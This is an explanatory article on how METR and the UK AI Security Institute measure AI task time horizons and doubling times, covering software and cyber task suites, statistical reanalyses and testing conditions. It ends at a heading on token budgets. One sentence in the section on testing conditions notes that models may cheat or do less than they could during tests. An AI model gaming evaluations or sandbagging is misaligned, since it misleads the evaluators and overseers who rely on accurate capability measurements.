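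Every new estimate in the table lies within the old interval. But older models moved down and newer ones moved up, so the line became steeper. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 there are 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1, over the same stretch of time. METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon changed accordingly:

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
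| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two long-run figures agree partly because they share data. METR did not rerun any model from before 2023 on TH1.1 and used the TH1 estimates for the early part of the TH1.1 trend line. For the later periods, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers TH1.1 the better suite but accepts that the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

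The estimated growth rate depends more on the period fitted than on the task suite. On TH1.1, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year when fitted to models released since 2019, sevenfold for those since 2023 and 17-fold for those since 2024. These periods are easy to mix up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original result was seven months, and four months is close to the 131 days that METR later found for models released since 2023.

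By spring 2026, TH1.1 also lacked enough long tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that the existing suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

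METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It presents evaluations of public models that bear on how far AI could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update also covers tasks that require judgment, which models still do less well than coding.

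The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives tenfold yearly growth on the longer TH2 tasks, which is a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is almost the same as the TH1 result for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days on TH1.1. This November figure is therefore good evidence that fast growth has continued on longer tasks, but it doesn't show that growth has sped up further.

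Relying on estimated task lengths could matter more as suites add longer tasks. Suppose the time horizon appears to have grown tenfold in a year, and METR timed the tasks near the starting horizon but estimated the lengths of those near the final one. If the estimates are twice the true times, the horizon really grew fivefold, and the doubling time was 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Over several years, the same error would affect the slope of the trend much less.

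### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take a person four hours. The most common mistake is to read the horizon as the length of time an AI can work by itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, for example, says that AI has been doubling the time it can "stay on task". Agents usually finish tasks faster than people do, which METR attributes largely to their writing code in one go and having to look up fewer things. An agent that ran for days on a task and failed would not raise its horizon.

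A model with a four-hour horizon will reliably solve some four-hour tasks and never solve others, as METR found with GPT-5, rather than having an even chance on each. This makes "80% horizon" ambiguous. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the length at which a model would solve a task of average difficulty 80% of the time from the length at which it would solve 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The second length is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate. A reply on behalf of METR's analysis explains that its method comes closer to the second meaning. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the post's own statistical model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and five minutes for randomly chosen tasks.

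A time horizon reflects how long tasks take someone who is new to the project. On a few of METR's own software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A four-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be between 13 and 48 minutes if based on maintainers' times, so a company that takes it to mean four hours of its experienced staff's work will expect too much of the agents.

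Even then, a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes severely. These are good reasons not to apply the horizon directly to a job. They are weaker as an objection to the trend, which was similar on messier tasks, although none of those tasks had all the features Witkin finds missing. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

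In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and some commentators concluded that the model had exhausted the test. Marcus objected that this is true only at 50% success, and that the suite would still have room for improvement at 80% or 95%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, which supports Marcus's point because it is well within the range of METR's tasks. The 50% horizon may still be more useful to someone who can easily check the output and try again. Where a mistake is serious or hard to notice, even the 80% horizon may not be strict enough, since it allows one failure in five.

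## The AI Security Institute's doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI applies METR's method to its own cyber security tasks. Its most widely quoted result is that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every eight months. AISI has since replaced that figure with a much shorter doubling time, which its latest analysis suggests is partly due to the low token limit AISI sets for the models.

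| Date of estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50%, with the same result at 80% | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months |
| February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| About July 2026 | 80% | Models from the past year | No figure in months, but growth is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million |

### The tasks and their lengths

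The estimates come from AISI's narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises that security professionals call capture-the-flag tasks. In each one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for instance by attacking a web application or figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. The tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs.

The number of tasks differs between publications. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks so that AISI can compare new models with old ones. Eight of the 70 are at expert level. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used 71 tasks, and another AISI analysis from the same summer used 78. Estimates made months apart may rest on somewhat different tasks, which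 could affect the doubling times. METR's recent doubling times became about a fifth shorter when it enlarged its own suite.

AISI used experts' estimates for the length of every task in the chart it published in December 2025. By May 2026, it had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and still used estimates for the rest.

Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has just a few human completion times for these six. A model that always solves five of them and never the sixth scores 83%, while one that solves only four scores 67%, so a single task can make the difference between scoring above and below 80% at that length. AISI accepts that a larger sample of long tasks could move its time-horizon estimates in either direction.

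### Eight months as an upper bound

AISI described the eight-month figure in its December 2025 report as "an estimated upper bound". The bound is on the doubling time, not the pace of improvement, so AISI thought that task lengths might be doubling faster than every eight months.

Two limitations described earlier could hide faster progress. AISI tested later versions of some older models, and it limited models to fewer tokens than they could have used. That shortfall probably hadn't grown much by then, so it should have had little effect on the slope. In March 2026 AISI reported, from work with the security company Irregular, that extra tokens had rarely changed results until recently, because many models got stuck early. It had seen frontier models make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger only since November 2025. The token limit is therefore a bigger problem for the later estimates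 than for this one.

Eight months is also not a strict upper bound, because some errors would make the estimated doubling time too short. If the experts overestimated the time needed for long tasks by more than for short ones, the horizon grew less than the chart shows.

The report gives rough values for the start and end of the trend, which allow a simple check. Models could complete tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 and of over an hour by mid-2025, about 28 months later. Using ten minutes and one hour exactly gives:

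doubling time = 28 months / log₂(60 / 10) = 28 / 2.6 ≈ 11 months

That is longer than AISI's supposed upper bound. But "less than ten minutes" could mean five, and "over an hour" could mean 80 minutes. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 11-fold in 28 months, and several plausible pairs of starting and ending values come close to that.

| Early 2023 | Mid-2025 | Doublings | Doubling time |
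|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 2.6 | 10.8 months |
| 7 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.1 | 9.0 months |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.6 | 7.8 months |
| 7 minutes | 80 minutes | 3.5 | 8.0 months |

The rounded values are consistent with a doubling time of eight months but can't confirm it. AISI fitted its line to all the leading models in the period, so the line doesn't have to pass through the first and last models.

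### From eight months to 4.7

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared. AISI published the figure in May and described it as an acceleration from the November estimate.

However, the two estimates cover different periods, so both could be correct. An eight-month doubling time implies 3.5 doublings between early 2023 and mid-2025. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from about October 2024, 1.9 of those doublings came in the last nine months and the other 1.6 in the first 19 months, or about one a year. The revision could therefore reflect growth that sped up in late 2024 and has been steady since, with no change in pace between November 2025 and February 2026. AISI had also begun to replace experts' estimates with measured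 times, and it is unclear from the two published figures how much this contributed to the revision.

AISI's horizons look shorter after its change from a 50% to an 80% success rate. It put the 50% horizon at over an hour in mid-2025, but its 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, is only 16 minutes. This gap is similar to the four- to sixfold gap between 50% and 80% horizons on METR's tasks, so it does not mean that models got worse.

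With so few models in the fit, one unusual result could change the slope a lot. AISI checked this by refitting the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth per year.

This suggests that the result does not depend much on the choice of models, but the range is not a confidence interval. Every refit used the same tasks, estimated task lengths and token limit. If the six longest tasks are shorter than AISI estimates, that error affects every refit. The refits also include only models that AISI tested before April 2026.

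### The two models above the trend

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did far better than either trend implied. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

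The size of the jump is hard to measure because a time horizon can only be estimated from a mixture of successes and failures, which shows where success starts to fall off. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so no finite horizon is the best fit. For example, suppose the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier worked example. A 50% horizon of 12 hours predicts that the model will solve half of 12-hour tasks, a horizon of 120 hours predicts 91%, and one of 1,200 hours predicts 99%.

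AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable and because, without it, the strongest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons with its usual method. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed so rarely that the upper ends of their error bars are very high.

The limit also distorts the trend, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Around the start of July, AISI published estimates at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. With the larger budget, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier rose from about two hours to 14 hours.

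To get these numbers, AISI added a penalty for extreme values to its curve fit. The penalty keeps the estimate finite when a model almost never fails, but it also partly determines the result. The 14-hour horizon warrants particular caution because it is probably an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours. The two-hour figure seems low for a frontier that includes Mythos Preview. AISI may have read it off the trend line, which the newest models exceed, or the penalty may have pulled it down.

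For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, measured in doublings per month, at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The doubling time at the larger budget is therefore the one at the smaller budget divided by about 1.6. AISI gives no new doubling time in months in its text. Dividing the 4.7-month estimate by 1.6 would give 2.9 months, but this is only an illustration, because that estimate starts in late 2024 and comes from the older fitting method.

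AISI seems not to have published a new doubling time since. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no further update on cyber time horizons. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), posted on 1 December, reports a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. AISI also saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The new evidence in AISI's December post comes from an attack on a simulated network, which AISI does not convert into a task length. This evidence supports the view that 4.7 months is out of date, but it doesn't provide a new doubling time.

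### Agreement with METR and with other cyber estimates

AISI compared its February estimate of 4.7 months with the doubling time on METR's software tasks. It took METR's 80% time horizons for frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onwards and calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Both are close to AISI's estimate, but the match is specific to this success rate and period. METR's own doubling time for the 50% horizon of models released since 2024 is 89 days, or 2.9 months.

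METR's tasks are different, so the match makes it unlikely that the 4.7 months came from a peculiarity of capture-the-flag exercises. It is weaker evidence against errors that the two bodies share. Both rely mostly on estimated lengths for their longest tasks, which strongly influence the latest horizons. They also test many of the same models, so if several unusually strong models happened to come out in 2025, both trend lines would become steeper. The subjects overlap too, since METR's tasks include some on cyber security, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes. The agreement is good evidence that recent models improved at a similar pace on two sets of computing tasks, but much weaker evidence that human working time is the right scale for measuring them, because neither result tests that assumption.

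Two other studies of cyber tasks also used METR's method. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) cites his own result from June 2025, which combined five benchmarks. He found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of the time. AISI's tasks gave a doubling time of eight months and, for mid-2025, a horizon of over an hour at the same success rate, about ten times Peters's figure.

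Lyptus Research later ran a study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

The estimated doubling times for recent models are 4.2 months from METR's data, 4.7 from AISI and 5.7 from Lyptus, or yearly growth of about 7.2-fold, 5.9-fold and 4.3-fold. All three growth rates are well above the 2.8-fold that an eight-month doubling time implies. After two years, the fastest of the three would give a time horizon almost three times as long as the slowest.

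### How the eight-month claim spread

AISI described the eight-month doubling time in three ways in the same report. Beside the chart, it wrote that the duration of cyber tasks was rising and that eight months was an upper bound on the doubling time. In the executive summary, it wrote that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months, but it didn't mention the upper bound. A paragraph earlier, in the sentence most likely to be quoted, it wrote that "performance in some areas" was doubling at that rate.

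The last version leaves out that task length is what doubles. Many readers would take "performance" to mean test scores, especially because the summary then gives several. They could conclude that models get twice as many answers right every eight months, which AISI did not find.

The word "areas" is also broader than what AISI had measured, since its only doubling time was for cyber tasks. But AISI's report cited METR's work on mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming, and described the doubling times in other fields as similar. That makes "some areas" defensible as a summary of the wider literature.

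The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was worded more carefully. It refers to the duration of "some cyber tasks" and adds that the report does not predict the future. AISI left the doubling time out of the five key findings it published the same day.

News coverage used both the narrow and the broad wording. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025) said that the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* instead reported that the systems' performance was doubling "in some critical areas". In May 2026, The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* described both of AISI's estimates as doublings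 of "AI cyber task performance". The Decoder's headline on the Lyptus study likewise replaced task length with "capabilities".

AISI fitted the two trends to past results and stated that they were not predictions, but in May the National CIO Review treated them as forecasts that the new models had beaten, and Help Net Security called them projections in its headline. The two models' results showed that the old growth rates no longer described the frontier. AISI also made separate forecasts, and by December it acknowledged that cyber progress in 2026 had exceeded them even though it kept revising them upwards, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

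## What statistical reanalysis does to the doubling times

METR publishes the results behind its time horizons, and several other people have refitted them under different assumptions. METR has also tested its own choices in two research notes. These analyses hardly change the long-run doubling time of roughly seven months, but they change the horizons of individual models a great deal. The faster rate since 2024 depends on a handful of models and on long tasks whose human completion times METR mostly estimated.

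### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's curve assumes that each time the time a human needs for a task doubles, the task gets harder for a model by the same amount, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption and refitted METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, using a combination of two standard techniques.

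The first, item-response theory, comes from educational testing. A student's percentage on an exam depends on how hard the questions were, so the method gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × θ

Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is a slope that all models share. METR uses a simpler, related method that sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only the models' parameters. Kwa and colleagues preferred this because in full item-response theory one model's score can depend on how the others performed, and researchers still have to convert the ability scores into minutes.

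The second technique is the spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, whose steepness can vary along its length. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline to relate the time a task takes humans to its typical difficulty, and allowed individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

Nguyen and Fithian's spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, which is why they found that a tenfold gain is easier in that range than above it. To check whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they fitted the curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The spline beat a straight-line version on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those models' new horizons fall outside METR's original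 confidence intervals.

Models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024. Lee gives METR's horizons as four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Nguyen and Fithian's own results suggest that the flat stretch did not make METR's trend overstate progress in those years. When they rescaled their ability scores to METR's units, the scores almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR fits a straight line, which cannot follow the flat stretch, and uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so the resulting horizon behaves much like an ability score.

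METR's doubling time therefore still holds as a rate of improvement on these tasks, but the conversion into minutes is less reliable. A small gain in ability would raise a corrected horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, so a doubling time calculated only from corrected horizons in that range would be very short and would mean little. Nguyen and Fithian did not study AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI's first trend also started below ten minutes. If small gains in ability caused similarly large jumps there, the trend's early growth would be hard to interpret.

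Longer tasks could cause the same problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If the line flattened, horizons would rise sharply even if the models improved little, and if it steepened, progress would seem to stall.

METR (2026) had already agreed in January that some kind of spline would be better, but thought it had too few tasks to estimate more parameters and wanted a method that readers could easily understand. In March, METR (2026) tried a separate spline for each model, among other curves, and found that a logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted unseen tasks best. Nguyen and Fithian use one spline for all 26 models, which adds few parameters and so avoids most of the problem of having too few tasks.

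### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people or from a researcher's estimate. The robustness check by ErnestScribbler, posted on 29 November 2026, carries this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time, which widens the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than other professionals by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation.

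It can stay so stable because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor c only adds a constant to the logarithm of each horizon:

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

The slope therefore changes only if the error varies with task length. METR's estimates for GPT-4o (May 2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), released about 18.4 months apart, illustrate the difference between an error that varies with task length and one that doesn't.

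| Assumption about METR's human times | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are correct | 5 min | 320 min | 6 | 3.1 months |
| All are twice too long | 2.5 min | 160 min | 6 | 3.1 months |
| Only those of long tasks are twice too long | 5 min | 160 min | 5 | 3.7 months |

METR trusts the long-run trend because its tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of human times, or about 13 doublings, so one false doubling would change the long-run rate by only about 8%. But METR also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that people have not completed most of the long tasks under timed conditions, so a consistent error in the lengths of those tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

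The direction of such an error is uncertain. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, its time estimates for hard tasks are too short, its horizons for recent models are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate. Leaving out failed attempts could have a similar effect, although METR replies that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length.

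Noise in the task lengths has the opposite effect. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be the ones whose lengths are most overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but had no substantial effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, the correction would lengthen the doubling time by about 10%, from 2.9 months to 3.2. METR puts little weight on the exact correction, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

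Witkin objects that METR's timings come from a very small and biased group of people, drawn from its staff's peers. METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than its contractors but argues that consistency matters more than exactly who is timed. That is a good answer for the doubling time if the bias is about the same for short and long tasks, but the horizons themselves could still easily be off by a factor of two.

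### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the suite

By February 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the strongest models failed. It first estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. The March correction to its curve fit, which effectively removed a penalty on steep curves, lowered the estimate to 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of the interval was still about 13 times the bottom, down from about 16 times.

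The interval is lopsided because some of METR's resamples leave out several of the few long tasks that the model failed, and the remaining tasks put almost no upper limit on its estimated horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Extra runs of the same tasks would not narrow METR's estimates much, because a fifth or sixth run mostly repeats the results of the first few. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every run of a task about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%. METR needs more long tasks instead. It doubled their number in January, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But a month later, the upper limit for the new Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. AISI has the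 same difficulty with its six longest cyber tasks.

The shape of the fitted curve also begins to matter when a model's horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. In one experiment, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Using other reasonable curves, METR got 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two.

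A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve. With only METR's private tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference from the estimate on all tasks comes from a few public machine learning problems where the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found the scores legitimate. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

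In December 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argued that month that nobody should draw large conclusions about timelines, or about one model's quality, from so few tasks. METR largely agrees about single models. In its January note, METR wrote that it is pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. It defended only the trend, which draws on horizons that span several orders of magnitude.

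### A change of pace or one outlier

METR's doubling time gets shorter the later the period starts, from 196 days for models released since 2019 to 89 days for those released since 2024. A later start also leaves fewer record-setting models for METR to fit a trend to, and the January results included only 11 in total.

The long-run doubling time is about the same whether or not the fit is limited to record-setting models. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a line to 32 models released between 2019 and November 2025, whether or not they set records, and found that the 80% horizon doubled every 6.8 months (interval 6.0 to 7.8). Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 204 days, or 6.7 months, for record-setting models at the same success rate.

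METR's two-step procedure, which first estimates the horizons and then fits a line through them, doesn't seem to explain the faster recent rate either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used TH1.1 results to estimate abilities, task difficulties and the trend together, and found a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days for models since 2023. Because both analyses use the same tasks and human times, their agreement is a check on the statistics but not on the data.

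When a trend is fitted over a short period, a single model can change the doubling time considerably, especially if it is the most recent. A line through METR's horizons for four models from 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) gives a doubling time of 4.0 months. The table shows the doubling time after adding Claude Opus 4.6, using three horizon values from within its uncertainty interval.

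| Horizon assumed for Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time over all five models |
|---|---|
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.1 months |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.6 months |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 2.3 months |

Growth in early 2026 slowed, stayed about the same or nearly doubled in speed, depending on the fifth model's true horizon. Revising the horizon of a model at the start of the period can matter as much. On TH1.1, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which adds 1.2 doublings between that model and any later one whose horizon stayed the same.

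A lasting change in the doubling time takes months to become visible. If the doubling time dropped from seven months to four, the new trend would be only about 1.6 times as high as the old one after six months, and would take more than nine months to double it. METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction, so the first model or two after such a change would look like ordinary scatter. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than those error bars suggest.

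The case for faster growth since 2024 is strong by this standard, because several developers' models over about two years lie above the old seven-month line. The evidence for a further acceleration in early 2026 was weak when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and Lee concluded in April that it might be real or a statistical artefact. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, but its results on that suite could not show which, because its horizon was in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR's November results come from new tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues describe models' capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

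### Exponential, faster or slower

A doubling time is constant only if growth is exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to models' ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that bend upwards, and one that levels off. All four fitted the results available in early 2026 about equally well, but their forecasts differed. On average, the straight line reached a horizon of one month of work in September 2028, and the more steeply bending curve reached it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters use as a threshold for automating programming, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon.

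Someone replying on METR's behalf pointed out that the post left out models from before 2023, and guessed that with all the data the best fits would be the straight line and a curve that bends slightly upwards. When the post's author added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none captured the visible kink in 2024, when growth sped up. A forecaster therefore has to choose a shape largely on other grounds.

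METR reports that in its own test, which covered models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't rule out faster growth later. In its January note, it finds merit in the argument that an AI able to do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must eventually outpace any exponential. There is little evidence on when this would happen. METR notes that in a well-known forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing only the parameter for this effect can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

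*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds much faster growth by comparing models with people instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, the post defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

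The gap is so large because the new horizon is the point where two gently sloping curves cross. If people's success rate falls off 70% as steeply as the model's, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon lengthens the new horizon by 3.3 doublings. The crossing point is also very sensitive to the human success rate on long tasks, which METR distrusts because people can fail for unrelated reasons. In a discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's author conceded that the human data are not good enough for an accurate forecast and agreed that METR's fixed-threshold horizons probably grow exponentially. The faster figure therefore doesn't correct METR's doubling time, but it is a reason to think that 50% may be too strict a standard on tasks that most people fail.

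In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025. The curve's root-mean-square error was about five minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

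Measuring the errors in minutes favours the S-curve, because it gives the few longest horizons nearly all the weight. A five-minute error is trivial compared with GPT-5's horizon but about as long as GPT-4's. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same at any length. METR generally objects to S-curves because their early part looks exponential, so if growth has not yet slowed, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

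Later models have ruled out this particular S-curve. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the record horizon was around 100 minutes. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 289 minutes, and the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 300 minutes. *Position*, a version of the argument for the machine learning conference ICML, nevertheless has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

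Ge and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not depend on that ceiling. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for years, as one technology takes over from another, and then level off if no new one arrives. They put the inflection points at November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. Each factor can at most double after its inflection point, so on this model horizons would grow less than fourfold after June 2026. If horizons instead kept growing tenfold a year, the rate *METR Time Horizons* gives for METR's newer tasks, they would pass that limit in about seven months. Models released in early 2027 should therefore show whether reasoning has followed the predicted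 S-curve.

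## How testing conditions change the result

Testers choose the scaffold, the token budget and the instructions, and these choices can change a result as much as several months of model progress would. If the choices change over the years, or suit newer models better than older ones, they also distort the trend. A model's behavior during a test can also cause errors, for instance when it cheats or does less than it could.

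### Scaffolds

AISI measured the effect of elicitation by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. In 2025 its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold that a leading model used for cyber tasks. They revised the standing instructions, the command-line tool and the way the agent handled long tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new scaffold raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points over the previous best scaffold. AISI's apprentice-level cyber score rose about 40 points in the 18 months to the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, new models would take four or five months to match the gain from two weeks of engineering, although the two sets of tasks may differ.

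The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed. Under a fixed token limit, this efficiency raises scores too, because an agent that wastes fewer tokens gets further before it has to stop.

AISI reports the 10-point gain on its "development set" in the main text, but writes in the chart's caption that staff tuned the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. If staff tuned and measured on the same tasks, part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

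AISI also compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent that anyone outside AISI had built, using the programming benchmark SWE-bench. In late 2024, when the gap was widest, the outside scaffolds gave an "almost 40% increase in average success rate". AISI does not say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the minimal agent had solved 40% of the problems, the better one would have solved almost 80% if AISI meant percentage points, but almost 56% if it meant a relative increase, so the figure is of little use without the underlying scores.

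On SWE-bench, the minimal agents had improved faster than the best agents since late 2024, so the two curves were converging by 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less, the benchmark was close to saturation, or outside developers needed more time to build scaffolds for the newest models.

### Token budgets

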